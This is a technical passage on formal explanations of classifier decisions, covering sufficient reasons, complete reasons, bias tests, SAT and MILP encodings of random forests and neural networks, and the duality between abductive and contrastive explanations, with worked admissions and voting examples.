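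Darwiche and Hirth later warned that the 2018 algorithm could miss sufficient reasons. They classed it with methods that compute only a cover, a set of prime implicants that is equivalent to the function when joined with "or". A cover may omit redundant prime implicants, such as "X and Y" in the function "(X and Z) or (Y and not-Z)". The recursion described above does find "X and Y", by joining the two branches for Z with "and". *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (de Colnet and Marquis, 2023) proves that both the general recursion and its instance-specific form are complete. The warning therefore applies to programs that return covers, not to the recursion.

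### The congressional votes study

Shih and colleagues tried both kinds of explanation on a naive Bayes classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 yes/no votes. The classifier is 91.0% accurate and classifies 32,256 of the 65,536 possible voting records as Republican. Its compiled diagram has 630 nodes.

One Republican in the data voted yes on seven issues, and the classifier identified his party correctly. This decision has five minimum-cardinality explanations, each with three yes votes. In one of them, the three are his votes on freezing physicians' fees, aid to El Salvador and crime. This explanation is also the most frequent across all 32,256 Republican classifications, and fewer Republicans voted no on these three issues than on any others.

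The same decision has 30 sufficient reasons, and the two shortest contain nine votes each. One of these has yes votes on the three issues above and on the right to sue under the Superfund programme, and no votes on the budget resolution, a ban on anti-satellite tests, aid to the Nicaraguan Contras, the MX missile and duty-free exports. With these nine votes fixed, the classifier predicts "Republican" for all 128 combinations of the other seven. Across all the decisions the classifier can make, there are 506 sufficient reasons. They contain between 9 and 13 votes, and 308 contain exactly 10.

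The gap between three votes and nine arises because the classifier is not monotone in the original coding, where 1 means yes. On some issues a no vote is evidence for "Republican", and the three-vote explanation depends on 13 no votes that it does not list. If 1 instead stood for whichever answer favours "Republican" on each issue, the classifier would be monotone, and the minimum-cardinality explanations of this decision would also have nine votes. Unlike sufficient reasons, minimum-cardinality explanations therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of coding.

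### The complete reason

Thirty sufficient reasons are hard to take in one by one. Darwiche and Hirth define the complete reason for a decision as all its sufficient reasons joined with "or". For example, an applicant with a good GPA and nothing else has two sufficient reasons for rejection: the absence of W and F, and the absence of W and E. The complete reason simplifies to "not-W and (not-F or not-E)". She was rejected because she has no work experience and lacks at least one of F and E.

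It is possible to compute this condition without listing the sufficient reasons. Darwiche and Marquis (2021), in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, introduced an operation for this purpose, universal literal quantification. For a binary feature with literal x and a class formula Δ, it is

∀x · Δ = (Δ | x) and (x or (Δ | not-x)),

where Δ | x is the formula Δ with x set to true, and Δ | not-x is Δ with x set to false. Applying the operation to each of the instance's feature values, in any order, gives the complete reason.

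The class formula for rejection is the negation of "WG or WFE or FEG":

(not-W or not-G) and (not-W or not-F or not-E) and (not-F or not-E or not-G).

The applicant has a good GPA, so one of her literals is G. Setting G to true reduces the formula to "not-W and (not-F or not-E)". Setting it to false leaves "not-W or not-F or not-E". The operation therefore gives

[not-W and (not-F or not-E)] and [G or not-W or not-F or not-E].

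The second bracket is true whenever the first is, so it can be dropped. Repeating the operation for not-W, not-F and not-E changes nothing further, and the result is the complete reason given above.

Darwiche and Marquis interpret quantification as a way of selecting instances. The original formula is true of all ten rejected applicants, and the complete reason is true of six. The other four have a weak GPA and would be admitted with a good one, so their rejection cannot have the same justification as that of an applicant with a good GPA. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, show that in general the complete reason is true of exactly those instances whose feature values in common with the original instance are enough to guarantee the decision.

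OR-decomposable circuits give complete reasons in linear time because this operation can be applied to each literal separately. Quantifying an "and" is the same as quantifying each of its parts, and in these circuits the same is true of every "or". At the literals, the operation keeps those that are true of the instance and replaces the others with "false". The rejection formula above is OR-decomposable, so replacing not-G with "false" in both places gives the complete reason.

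Darwiche and Ji give an equally simple rule for decision diagrams. An end node gets the condition "true" if it carries the class to be explained and "false" otherwise. At a test node, an instance with value x follows one edge, and the condition is

(condition at the child it goes to) and (x or condition at the other child).

The table applies this rule to the same rejected applicant, starting from the bottom of the admissions diagram.

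| Node | Applicant's value | Condition for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| G | present | false |
| E1 (has W and F) | absent | false |
| E2 (has F, lacks W) | absent | not-E |
| F1 (has W) | absent | false |
| F2 (lacks W) | absent | not-F or not-E |
| W | absent | not-W and (not-F or not-E) |

Computing the complete reason takes one step per node, so the time and the size of the result grow linearly with the diagram, even if the decision has exponentially many sufficient reasons. The prime implicants of the complete reason are exactly the sufficient reasons. Its prime implicates, the corresponding minimal "or" conditions, are the contrastive explanations. For features with more than two values, the general reason can provide more information.

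Many questions about a decision can be answered from the complete reason alone. A feature value belongs to every sufficient reason if the complete reason cannot be true once that value is set to false. In the example, the complete reason cannot be true without not-W, so the applicant's lack of work experience is part of every sufficient reason. Darwiche and Hirth prove that when features are binary, changing any one such value reverses the decision. If the applicant had work experience, she would have W and G, and the classifier would admit her.

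The complete reason also precisely defines statements of the form "even if ... because ...". If the applicant were applying for the first time, the complete reason for her rejection would be "not-W and not-E". The classifier would therefore reject her even if she were a first-time applicant, because she has no work experience and failed the exam.

### Decisions that depend on a protected feature

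Protected features, such as ethnicity or gender, should play no part in certain decisions. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features could reverse it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when each of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature.

If some sufficient reason contains no protected feature, it still holds when only protected features change, so the decision stays the same. Conversely, if no change to the protected features could reverse the decision, then the unprotected values together guarantee the decision, and some minimal subset of them is a sufficient reason with no protected feature.

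The test needs only the complete reason. It replaces every literal of an unprotected feature with "true" and checks whether the result is true for all values of the protected features. If not, the decision is biased. The test takes linear time because a complete reason never contains both a literal and its negation.

Darwiche and Hirth illustrate the test with a different admissions classifier, which also considers whether applicants come from a rich hometown (R). Its formula is

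[E and ((F and (G or W)) or (not-F and R))] or (G and R and W),

and R is the protected feature. Scott has applied before but is positive on everything else. His sufficient reasons are EGR, ERW, GRW and "E and R and not-F". All four contain R, and replacing the other literals with "true" leaves just R, so his admission is biased. If he came from a poorer hometown, the classifier would reject him.

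Robin is positive on all five features. Her sufficient reasons are EFG, EFW, EGR, ERW and GRW. EFG does not contain R and becomes "true" under the replacement, so her admission is unbiased. But her reasons show that the classifier can make biased decisions about other people. Since EGR is minimal, E and G do not guarantee admission without R, so the decision for some applicant with E and G must depend on R. For example, the classifier rejects an applicant with only E and G, but would admit her if she came from a rich hometown.

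Darwiche and Hirth prove that a classifier can make a biased decision if and only if a protected feature appears in a sufficient reason for at least one of its decisions. A single decision can therefore show that a classifier is biased, but not that it is unbiased, because the protected feature may matter only in other decisions.

### Too many reasons to list

A function of n binary features can have on the order of 3^n/n prime implicants, far more than its 2^n instances when n is large. A single decision can also have exponentially many sufficient reasons, even if the classifier is a decision tree. This limits any method that lists them all, however compact the diagram is.

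Finding one sufficient reason is easy. A greedy algorithm starts with all of the instance's feature values and tries to remove them one at a time, keeping a value only if the remaining values don't guarantee the decision without it. Each check is fast on a decision diagram. But the result depends on the order of removal and may be much longer than the shortest sufficient reason.

The shortest reasons are harder to find. Even for decision trees, deciding whether a sufficient reason with at most k features exists is NP-complete. Darwiche and Ji's algorithm searches the complete reason for sufficient reasons with no features, then with one, then with two, and stops at the first length that yields any. When a condition joins two parts with "and", the algorithm first finds ways to satisfy one part. It then tries to satisfy the other by reusing features it has already chosen and adding only as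 many new ones as the length limit still allows.

The experiments covered 13,963 decisions by ten decision trees and five compiled Bayesian networks, with a limit of 60 seconds per decision. Listing all sufficient reasons exceeded the limit on 2,222 decisions, while finding all the shortest ones exceeded it on only 37. The table shows averages for the compiled networks, using only the decisions on which both methods finished.

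| Network | Features | Nodes | Sufficient reasons | Shortest reasons | Time, all (s) | Time, shortest (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| andes | 24 | 5,454 | 78.8 | 2.6 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| emdec6g30 | 30 | 4,154 | 11.6 | 1.8 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| math-skills | 46 | 3,693,629 | 9.6 | 7.6 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| mooring | 22 | 14,468 | 145.4 | 20.9 | 2.40 | 4.00 |
| tcc4e38 | 38 | 22,508 | 14.4 | 2.6 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

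The size of the diagram is a poor guide to the number of reasons. The math-skills network has by far the largest diagram and the fewest sufficient reasons per decision. These figures may understate the difficulty, because the networks had no data sets and Darwiche and Ji used random instances. On the decision trees, random instances were much easier than real ones. A tree that classifies images of handwritten digits was much harder than the networks, and listing all reasons exceeded the limit for 622 of 1,000 test images.

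A user who wants more than the shortest reasons could request them one at a time and stop at any point. Enumeration complexity studies how the time needed to produce such a list grows. An algorithm runs in output-polynomial time if its total running time is polynomial in the combined size of the input and the complete list. It runs in incremental polynomial time if the time to produce the first k items is polynomial in k and the size of the input, which also bounds the time for users who stop early.

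De Colnet and Marquis prove that listing all prime implicants of a function takes incremental polynomial time if the function is represented as a decision diagram or as one of the more general circuits they study. Listing only the prime implicants that are sufficient reasons for a given decision appears to be harder. They show that an output-polynomial algorithm for this task, even on decision trees, would also give one for listing all minimal hitting sets of a collection of sets. A hitting set shares an element with every set in the collection, and it is minimal if removing any of its elements would break this property. Whether minimal hitting sets can be listed in output-polynomial time is a long-standing open question.

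The difference comes from the intermediate results. When the recursion computes all prime implicants, every one it finds for a branch remains in some form in the final list, so a branch's list is never longer than the final one. But sufficient reasons for a branch can disappear when the algorithm combines it with the other branch, so the algorithm could spend a long time on a large intermediate list and end with only a few reasons. This is evidence about the worst case and does not rule out fast enumeration for most decisions. For decision trees, a method already exists that runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential.

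Another approach is to leave the prime implicants in a diagram and select the relevant ones there. *Implicit Computation of Filtered Prime Implicants* (Liem and Dubslaff, 2026) uses Coudert and Madre's encoding, which adds two variables for each feature. One records whether the feature occurs in a prime implicant, and the other records whether the prime implicant requires it to be present or absent. One diagram can then represent a very large set of prime implicants. Three filters select from these by checking them against a chosen set of instances. The existential filter keeps prime implicants that are true of at least one chosen instance, the universal filter keeps those true of all of them, and the subset filter keeps those true of no instance outside the chosen set.

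If the chosen set contains a single instance, the existential filter returns its sufficient reasons. For a group of rejected applicants, the universal filter would return the reasons they all share. The filters can also exclude explanations that apply only to impossible cases. Liem and Dubslaff's example is an email program with optional encryption, which must use exactly one of Caesar, AES or RSA. Decryption is slow with AES or RSA. Treating impossible configurations as if they also had slow decryption gives five prime implicants, including "no encryption, but the Caesar method". No valid configuration satisfies this one, so the existential filter removes it. Three implicants remain after filtering: AES, RSA, and "encryption without the Caesar method". The last covers every valid configuration that the other two cover, so a further step keeps only that one.

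Liem and Dubslaff have published their software but leave measuring its speed to future work. Their method also builds the diagram of all prime implicants before it applies a filter, so it helps only if that diagram is small enough to build. For a single decision, the instance-specific recursion of Shih and colleagues avoids building the full diagram because it skips irrelevant prime implicants as it runs.

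## Finding explanations with SAT solvers

A compiled diagram represents every decision a classifier can make, which is more than a person needs to understand one decision. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva instead keep the classifier as a set of constraints and use a solver to answer questions about a single decision.

### The entailment query

A SAT solver can check whether a few of an instance's feature values guarantee its class. They do exactly when no other instance has the same values but a different class, so the solver searches for one. It receives constraints that describe the classifier, fix the chosen feature values, and require a different class. If all the constraints can hold together, the solver returns a counterexample. If it proves that they cannot, the values guarantee the class, provided that the constraints describe the classifier correctly.

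In its integer form, the admissions classifier admits an applicant if 5W + 2F + E + 5G ≥ 8, so it rejects anyone whose sum is at most 7. To test whether F, E and G guarantee admission, the solver sets all three to 1 and looks for a value of W with 5W + 8 ≤ 7. There is none, so the three values are sufficient. To test E and G alone, it looks for values of W and F with 5W + 2F + 6 ≤ 7. Setting both to 0 works, which gives the rejected applicant who has only a passed exam and a good GPA.

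The same query can check explanations from other methods. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) tested anchors for neural networks on three image datasets. The anchor's pixels guaranteed the class for 25% of handwritten digits, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of small colour photographs, even though the test let the other pixels change only slightly.

### Deleting features one at a time

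Ignatiev and colleagues find a sufficient reason with the greedy procedure described earlier for decision diagrams, but they replace each check on the diagram with a solver call. The algorithm frees one feature at a time, letting it take any value, and fixes it again if the class is no longer guaranteed.

The table follows the algorithm for the applicant who is positive on all four features, starting with W.

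| Feature tested | Values still fixed | Is rejection possible? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | F, E, G | no | free W |
| F | E, G | yes, if W and F are absent | keep F |
| E | F, G | yes, if W and E are absent | keep E |
| G | F, E | yes, if W and G are absent | keep G |

The result is the sufficient reason FEG. If the algorithm tries F first and then E, it can free both but must keep W and G, so it returns WG. Of the 24 possible orders, the six that start with W give FEG, the six that start with G give WFE, and the other twelve give WG.

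The algorithm needs to test each feature only once. It keeps a feature when freeing it lets the solver find an instance with a different class. Later steps only free more features, so that instance remains possible and the feature remains necessary. The algorithm therefore makes one solver call per feature, so four calls for the applicant and 784 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels.

Features that pass separate tests can't always be freed together. The classifier would admit this applicant without W or without G, but would reject her without both. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that the tests therefore can't simply be divided among parallel processors. An algorithm can still save calls by testing a group of features together. If the class can't change with the whole group free, one call is enough to free them all. Otherwise, the algorithm splits the group in half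 and tries again. VeriX+, a leading program for explaining neural networks, works this way.

The order of testing visibly affects explanations of images. Ignatiev and colleagues first tested the pixels of handwritten digits from the top left to the bottom right, and the pixels that remained were mostly in the lower part of the image. Starting with the pixels furthest from the centre, or with the dark ones, gave different explanations of the same decision. All are equally correct, so a user can choose the order that gives the most readable explanation.

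### Minimal and smallest explanations

FEG is a minimal explanation but not a smallest one, because WG has fewer values. The deletion algorithm always returns a minimal explanation, but only some deletion orders give a smallest one.

Finding a smallest explanation is harder because it requires searching through many sets of feature values. Checking even one set is hard, since the set must guarantee the class for every combination of the other features' values. The problem is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so it probably has no fast algorithm even on a machine that could answer any NP question in a single step. In the worst case, the number of solver calls grows exponentially with the number of features. Ignatiev and colleagues' algorithm tries the smallest possible candidates first and uses hitting sets to skip those that earlier failed checks have ruled out.

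They measured the difference on 12 data sets with 9 to 32 features, using neural networks with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons. The table gives averages for some of the data sets.

| Data set | Features | Size, minimal | Time (s) | Size, smallest | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| voting | 16 | 4.56 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 0.25 |
| glass2 | 9 | 5.20 | 0.15 | 4.51 | 0.74 |
| cleve | 13 | 8.62 | 0.32 | 7.89 | 5.14 |
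| hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 0.06 | 9.39 | 2.89 |
| backache | 32 | 19.28 | 0.85 | unfinished | unfinished |

The smallest explanations in the table are at most about two features shorter on average, but for the hepatitis data they took nearly fifty times as long to find. On three of the 12 data sets, the search for smallest explanations did not finish all the instances within half an hour. Ignatiev and colleagues concluded that the benefit of shorter explanations was questionable given the extra time.

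The voting data are the congressional records described earlier. For the Republican whose shortest sufficient reasons contain nine votes under the naive Bayes classifier, minimal explanations of four neural networks' decisions contain three to five votes. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that the networks may generalize better. The comparison is weak evidence because the explanations are of different classifiers. A shorter explanation shows that a network's decision depends on fewer votes, but the network could be ignoring relevant ones.

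### Linear models need no solver

For naive Bayes classifiers, simple arithmetic can replace the solver. The applicant with all four features has log-odds of 5.83, which is her margin above the threshold of zero. In the worst case, a free feature takes its least favourable value, which lowers the log-odds by the feature's swing, the difference between its present weight and its lowest possible weight.

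| Feature | Weight if present | Weight if absent | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | +2.177 | −3.390 | 5.57 |
| W | +2.262 | −3.114 | 5.38 |
| F | +1.253 | −0.981 | 2.23 |
| E | +0.981 | −0.348 | 1.33 |

A set of features can be free if their swings add up to no more than the margin. Freeing W leaves a margin of 0.45, which is less than the swing of any other feature, so the remaining three form the explanation FEG. Freeing E and F instead leaves 2.26, which is less than the swing of either W or G, so the explanation is WG.

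The best strategy is to free the features with the smallest swings first. If any set of k features can be free, so can the k features with the smallest swings, because their total swing is no larger. This strategy therefore frees as many features as possible, and the features that stay fixed form a smallest sufficient reason. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, proved this for all linear classifiers with two classes. Sorting takes most of the time, so the running time is log-linear. The problem resembles the NP-hard knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items within a weight limit, but it is easier because every free feature counts the same.

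A similar method lists all the sufficient reasons. If every feature is absent, the log-odds are −8.68, so the swings of the fixed features must add up to at least 8.68. The algorithm goes through the features from the largest swing to the smallest and tries both fixing and freeing each one. Fixing G and W gives 10.94, which is enough. With G fixed and W free, both F and E must be fixed, which gives 9.13. With G free, fixing W, F and E gives 8.94. With both G and W free, F and E give only 3.56, so the algorithm abandons that branch. The three sufficient reasons are therefore WG, FEG and WFE. Each is minimal because the total was too low before the last feature was added, and that feature has the smallest swing in the set. The time between one reason and the next is also at most log-linear.

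Marques-Silva and his co-authors tested the method on naive Bayes classifiers for 37 data sets. Finding one reason took at most a few tens of microseconds. Listing all the reasons for a decision, up to a limit of one million, never took more than 12 seconds. The compiler from Darwiche's group finished compiling only 9 of the 37 classifiers within two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory. The compiler was at some disadvantage because it accepted only binary features, so the researchers replaced each feature with one yes/no feature per value, which made the classifiers larger.

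Sorting no longer works with more than two classes, because a feature has a different swing against each rival class and no single order is right for all of them. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) deals with this case in the linear last layer of an image classifier. Finding a minimal explanation is still fast, because checking a feature takes one subtraction per rival class, but finding a smallest one becomes a combinatorial optimization problem that is impractical with many features. The features here are the outputs of neurons in the previous layer, and those outputs must have known limits. The guarantee therefore covers fixing these outputs, not fixing pixels in the image.

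### Easy and hard models

The main difference between easy and hard models is how much work it takes to check whether a set of values guarantees the class.

| Model | How to check whether fixed values guarantee the class | Finding a minimal explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes and other linear models | compare the swings of the free features with the margin | easy |
| Decision trees and decision graphs | look for a path to another class that agrees with the fixed values | easy |
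| Monotone models | give every free feature its least favourable value and run the model once | easy if the model runs quickly |
| Random forests | SAT solver | hard |
| Boosted trees | MaxSAT, SMT or mixed-integer solver | hard |
| Neural networks | SMT or mixed-integer solver | hard |

For a monotone model, such as the admissions classifier, the check doesn't require access to the model's internals, and running the classifier once per feature is enough to find a minimal explanation.

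In the table, "easy" refers only to finding a minimal explanation. Finding a smallest explanation is still hard for decision trees, as Darwiche and Ji's experiments showed, but both tasks are easy for linear models with two classes.

Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, prove that even checking a proposed explanation of a random forest's decision is hard. The check requires a proof that the explanation's feature values guarantee the predicted class and, for each value, an instance showing that it is necessary. This task is complete for D^P, a complexity class for problems that combine these two kinds of question, so a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely.

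The proof turns formulas into forests. For the formula "WG or WFE or FEG", it uses five trees. Each of the three conjunctions has its own tree, which votes to admit exactly when that conjunction is true. The other two trees always vote to admit. An applicant who satisfies none of the conjunctions gets two of the five votes, and one who satisfies at least one gets three or more, so the forest makes the same decisions as the formula. Any formula of this type can be turned into a forest in the same way. A fast method for checking explanations of forests would therefore also be a fast method for checking prime implicants of all such formulas, a problem known to be D^P-complete.

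### Encoding a random forest

Izza and Marques-Silva also show how to write a random forest as a Boolean formula for a SAT solver. Their example is a forest of three trees that predicts heart disease from blocked arteries (B), good blood circulation (C), chest pain (P) and weight. Only one tree tests weight, and its threshold is 75, so a single variable H for "weight above 75" is enough. In general, the encoding has a variable for each interval between the thresholds in the forest.

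| Tree | Votes "disease" if |
|---|---|
| 1 | B and P |
| 2 | not-C and H |
| 3 | (C and B) or (not-C and P) |

Otherwise, each tree votes "no disease". The encoding turns every path through a tree into a rule. The first tree tests B and then P, so it has three paths:

- if B and P, then tree 1 votes "disease";
- if B and not-P, then tree 1 votes "no disease";
- if not-B, then tree 1 votes "no disease".

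Each rule becomes one clause. For instance, the first becomes "not-B or not-P or tree 1 votes 'disease'". Further clauses ensure that each tree votes for exactly one class.

The patient in the example has blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 70. Trees 1 and 3 vote "disease", so the forest predicts disease. To check whether some of these values guarantee the prediction, the encoding adds the condition that at least two trees vote "no disease". With three trees, this takes one clause for each of the three pairs of trees, requiring at least one tree in the pair to vote "no disease". With 100 trees there would be far too many combinations to list, so the encoding uses extra variables to count the votes.

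The deletion algorithm then makes four calls:

1. It frees B. The solver finds that the same patient without blocked arteries would get "no disease" votes from trees 1 and 2, so B stays.
2. It frees C. With blocked arteries and chest pain, trees 1 and 3 vote "disease" whether circulation is good or poor, so C can be free.
3. It frees P. Without chest pain, trees 1 and 2 vote "no disease", so P stays.
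4. It frees the weight. Trees 1 and 3 still vote "disease", so the weight can be free.

The explanation is that the patient has blocked arteries and chest pain. SAT researchers call this kind of result a minimal unsatisfiable subset, which is a set of constraints that cannot all hold together but could if any one of them were removed. The forest and the requirement that it predict another class are permanent constraints, and the feature values are the removable ones. Existing programs that find these subsets can therefore compute sufficient reasons without modification.

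Izza and Marques-Silva tested the encoding on 32 data sets with up to 64 features and 26 classes. Each forest had 100 trees, with depths from 3 to 8. Explanations took less than a second on average for all but three data sets. One of the harder forests, with 64 features and ten classes, had a formula with 36,708 variables and 70,224 clauses, and its explanations took 2.78 seconds on average. The method was faster than Anchor, the program that computes anchors, on 96% of the instances.

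Their data sets include ann-thyroid, and Ji and Darwiche later compiled a forest trained on the same data. Both teams used 100 trees. The solver took an average of 0.13 seconds per explanation, while compiling a forest into a tractable circuit took 2,228 seconds per class. The forests and computers differed, but at these speeds a solver could explain about 17,000 decisions in the time needed to compile one class. But the circuit gives the complete reason for a decision, while the deletion algorithm gives only one sufficient reason.

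Boosted trees need a different encoding because each tree contributes a numerical score instead of a vote. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a MaxSAT approach. A MaxSAT solver satisfies every compulsory clause and maximizes the total weight of the optional clauses it satisfies. If the compulsory clauses describe the trees and the fixed values, and the weights represent the scores, the solver can find the largest lead a rival class could have. The fixed values guarantee the prediction if no rival can take the lead.

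Solvers for other logical languages can also find explanations. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) uses answer set programming, in which the programmer writes logical rules and a solver finds the sets of facts that satisfy them. One program can then compute several kinds of explanation for decision trees and forests.

A forest can also stand in for a model that is too complex to encode. *A Model-Agnostic SAT-based Approach for Symbolic Explanation Enumeration* (2022) trains a random forest to imitate the original model, then explains the forest. For binary features and two classes, it encodes each tree as the simple condition that the tree predicts class 1 exactly when the instance follows none of the paths that end in class 0. Boumazouza and her co-authors note that an explanation guaranteed to be correct for the forest may be wrong for the original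 model.

### Encoding a neural network

Neural networks calculate with real numbers, so a purely Boolean encoding is rarely convenient. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers extend SAT solving to formulas that include arithmetic. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) works with linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers.

Each neuron in a typical network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant. It then applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative results with zero. The weighted sum is linear, so only the ReLU needs special treatment. Ignatiev and colleagues use an encoding with three new variables for each neuron: the output y, the discarded negative part s, and a switch z that is either 0 or 1. The constraints are

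weighted sum + constant = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0,

if z = 1, then y ≤ 0; if z = 0, then s ≤ 0.

The switch forces y or s to be zero. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b − 1 from inputs a and b. For a = 1 and b = 3, the result is −2, so y = 0, s = 2 and z = 1. For a = 3 and b = 1, the result is 4, so y = 4, s = 0 and z = 0.

To test a set of fixed values, the solver searches for an input that has those values and gives some rival class an output at least as large as the predicted class's. If the position of every switch were given, only linear constraints would remain, which are easy to solve. But 50 neurons have about 10^15 combinations of switch positions. The solver can rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case its running time still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

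In the 2018 experiments, the MILP solver was generally faster than the best SMT solver. For networks with 15 or 20 hidden neurons that distinguished images of two handwritten digits, the MILP solver took 53 seconds on average to find a minimal explanation, which contained about 64% of the 784 pixels. The SMT solvers found no explanation for any of these images within an hour, and neither type of solver found a smallest explanation.

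*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work by first calculating a range for every neuron. In the paper's example, input a lies between 0 and 0.7 and input b between 0.2 and 0.5. Two hidden neurons compute p = ReLU(a + b) and q = ReLU(a − b), and the outputs for the two classes are p + q and p − q. At a = 0.7 and b = 0.2, the outputs are 1.4 and 0.4, so the network predicts the first class.

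If b is free, p lies between 0.9 and 1.2 and q between 0.2 and 0.5. The first output is therefore at least 1.1 and the second is at most 1.0, so b is unnecessary and the algorithm doesn't need to call the solver. If a is free instead, the calculated ranges for the two outputs overlap, so the algorithm has to call the solver. The solver finds that the outputs are equal whenever a is 0.2 or less, so a must stay fixed. Even when a call is necessary, the ranges can make it easier, because a neuron whose weighted sum is always positive or always negative doesn't need a switch.

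Gomes and colleagues tested both versions of the algorithm on 20 images of handwritten digits. For a network with six layers of eight neurons, the ranges reduced the average time per image from 459 to 126 seconds. Total solver time for the 20 images fell from 9,152 to 0.13 seconds, so almost all of the remaining time went into other steps, such as calculating ranges and simplifying constraints. On a smaller network with four layers of eight neurons, the new version was slower than the original because these steps took more time than they saved.

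### Larger networks

These explanations hold for all possible values of the free pixels. Researchers who work with larger networks usually require only that the class stay the same when each free pixel changes slightly. This is a weaker guarantee, but tools for verifying neural networks can check it in much larger models.

Even this restricted check is hard on a large network, so Bassan and colleagues replace the network with a smaller one. They merge neurons that behave similarly and calculate a range for each output that always includes the original network's output. If a set of pixels guarantees the class in the smaller network, it also does so in the original. If the set fails in the smaller network, the algorithm runs the original network on the image that caused the failure. If the original also changes its class, the pixel under test is necessary. Otherwise the failure came from the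 merging, so the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. The final explanation is minimal for the original network.

The table gives the average time per image in seconds.

| Images | Original network only | With merged neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 208 | 122 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,838 | 1,180 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 23,504 | 10,235 |

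The last figure is still almost three hours for one image. Boumazouza and colleagues get much shorter times by returning to the arithmetic of linear models. Their program, FAME, calculates a linear upper limit on how far each rival class could move ahead of the predicted one. This gives every pixel a swing against each rival. The program can free a large group of pixels at once if their total swing against each rival fits within the margin for that rival. It then recalculates the limits and looks for more pixels to free.

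The resulting explanation is always sufficient, but it may include unnecessary pixels because the limits are conservative. An optional second stage uses VeriX+ to remove them. The table compares average explanation sizes and times for two fully connected and two convolutional networks.

| Network | VeriX+ alone: size | Time (s) | FAME: size | Time (s) | FAME, then VeriX+: size | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
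| MNIST, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 | 224 | 13.7 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 | 114 | 33.8 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 | 333 | 9.3 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 | 322 | 138.1 |

FAME was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks. Its explanations were larger on one network but smaller on the other three, even before the second stage. This is possible even though VeriX+ alone returns minimal explanations, because a minimal explanation can be much larger than the smallest one. The running times are not comparable with those of Bassan and colleagues, who used different networks and settings. Boumazouza and colleagues also explained decisions of ResNet-2B, a deeper network trained on CIFAR-10, for which exact methods alone are currently intractable. The linear limits become less precise as networks get deeper, so fewer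 pixels can be freed with certainty.

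## The duality between explanations and counterexamples

When a solver finds that some of an instance's feature values do not guarantee its class, it returns a second instance that shares those values but has a different class. Changing the features on which the two instances differ can therefore change the decision. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the class when all other features stay fixed.

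*From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) takes the term "contrastive explanation" from research on how people explain events. Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of another one, as when a rejected applicant asks why she was not admitted. The paper proves that the sufficient reasons for a decision are the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

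### Two admitted applicants

The applicant who is positive on all four features has three sufficient reasons: WG, WFE and FEG. One can find her contrastive explanations by checking Shih and colleagues' decision table for the decision she would get if she lost one or two features.

| Features lost | Features left | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | F, E, G | 0.6105 | admit |
| F | W, E, G | 0.9732 | admit |
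| E | W, F, G | 0.9890 | admit |
| G | W, F, E | 0.5642 | admit |
| W, F | E, G | 0.1438 | reject |
| W, E | F, G | 0.2933 | reject |
| W, G | F, E | 0.0060 | reject |
| F, E | W, G | 0.9057 | admit |
| F, G | W, E | 0.1218 | reject |
| E, G | W, F | 0.2552 | reject |

Losing any one feature does not lead to rejection, but losing both features in a pair does for five of the six pairs. Any three features include at least one of these five pairs, so no larger set is minimal. Her contrastive explanations are therefore {W, F}, {W, E}, {W, G}, {F, G} and {E, G}.

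These are exactly the minimal hitting sets of {W, G}, {W, F, E} and {F, E, G}. No feature belongs to all three reasons, so a hitting set needs at least two features. Every pair is a hitting set except {F, E}, which shares no feature with {W, G}.

The calculation also works in the other direction. A set that hits all five pairs but omits W must contain F, E and G, because each of them is paired with W. A set that omits G must contain W, F and E for the same reason. A set with both W and G already hits every pair. This gives back FEG, WFE and WG.

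The applicant with only W and G has one sufficient reason, WG. Her probability of admission falls from 0.9057 to 0.0426 without W and to 0.0354 without G, so her contrastive explanations are {W} and {G}. Each hits the sufficient reason, and {W, G} is the only minimal set that hits both explanations.

Ignatiev and colleagues point out that if a contrastive explanation has only one feature, that feature occurs in every sufficient reason, because a contrastive explanation must share a feature with each of them. Marques-Silva adds that a feature occurs in some sufficient reason exactly when it occurs in some contrastive explanation. For this applicant, F and E occur in neither kind of explanation, since gaining them would not affect her admission.

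### Why each kind determines the other

The proof and the solver queries both rely on the fact that a set of features guarantees the decision exactly when no change to the other features can flip that decision.

1. A set that guarantees the decision shares a feature with every contrastive explanation. If it shared none with one of them, all the features in that explanation would be free, and changing them could flip the decision.
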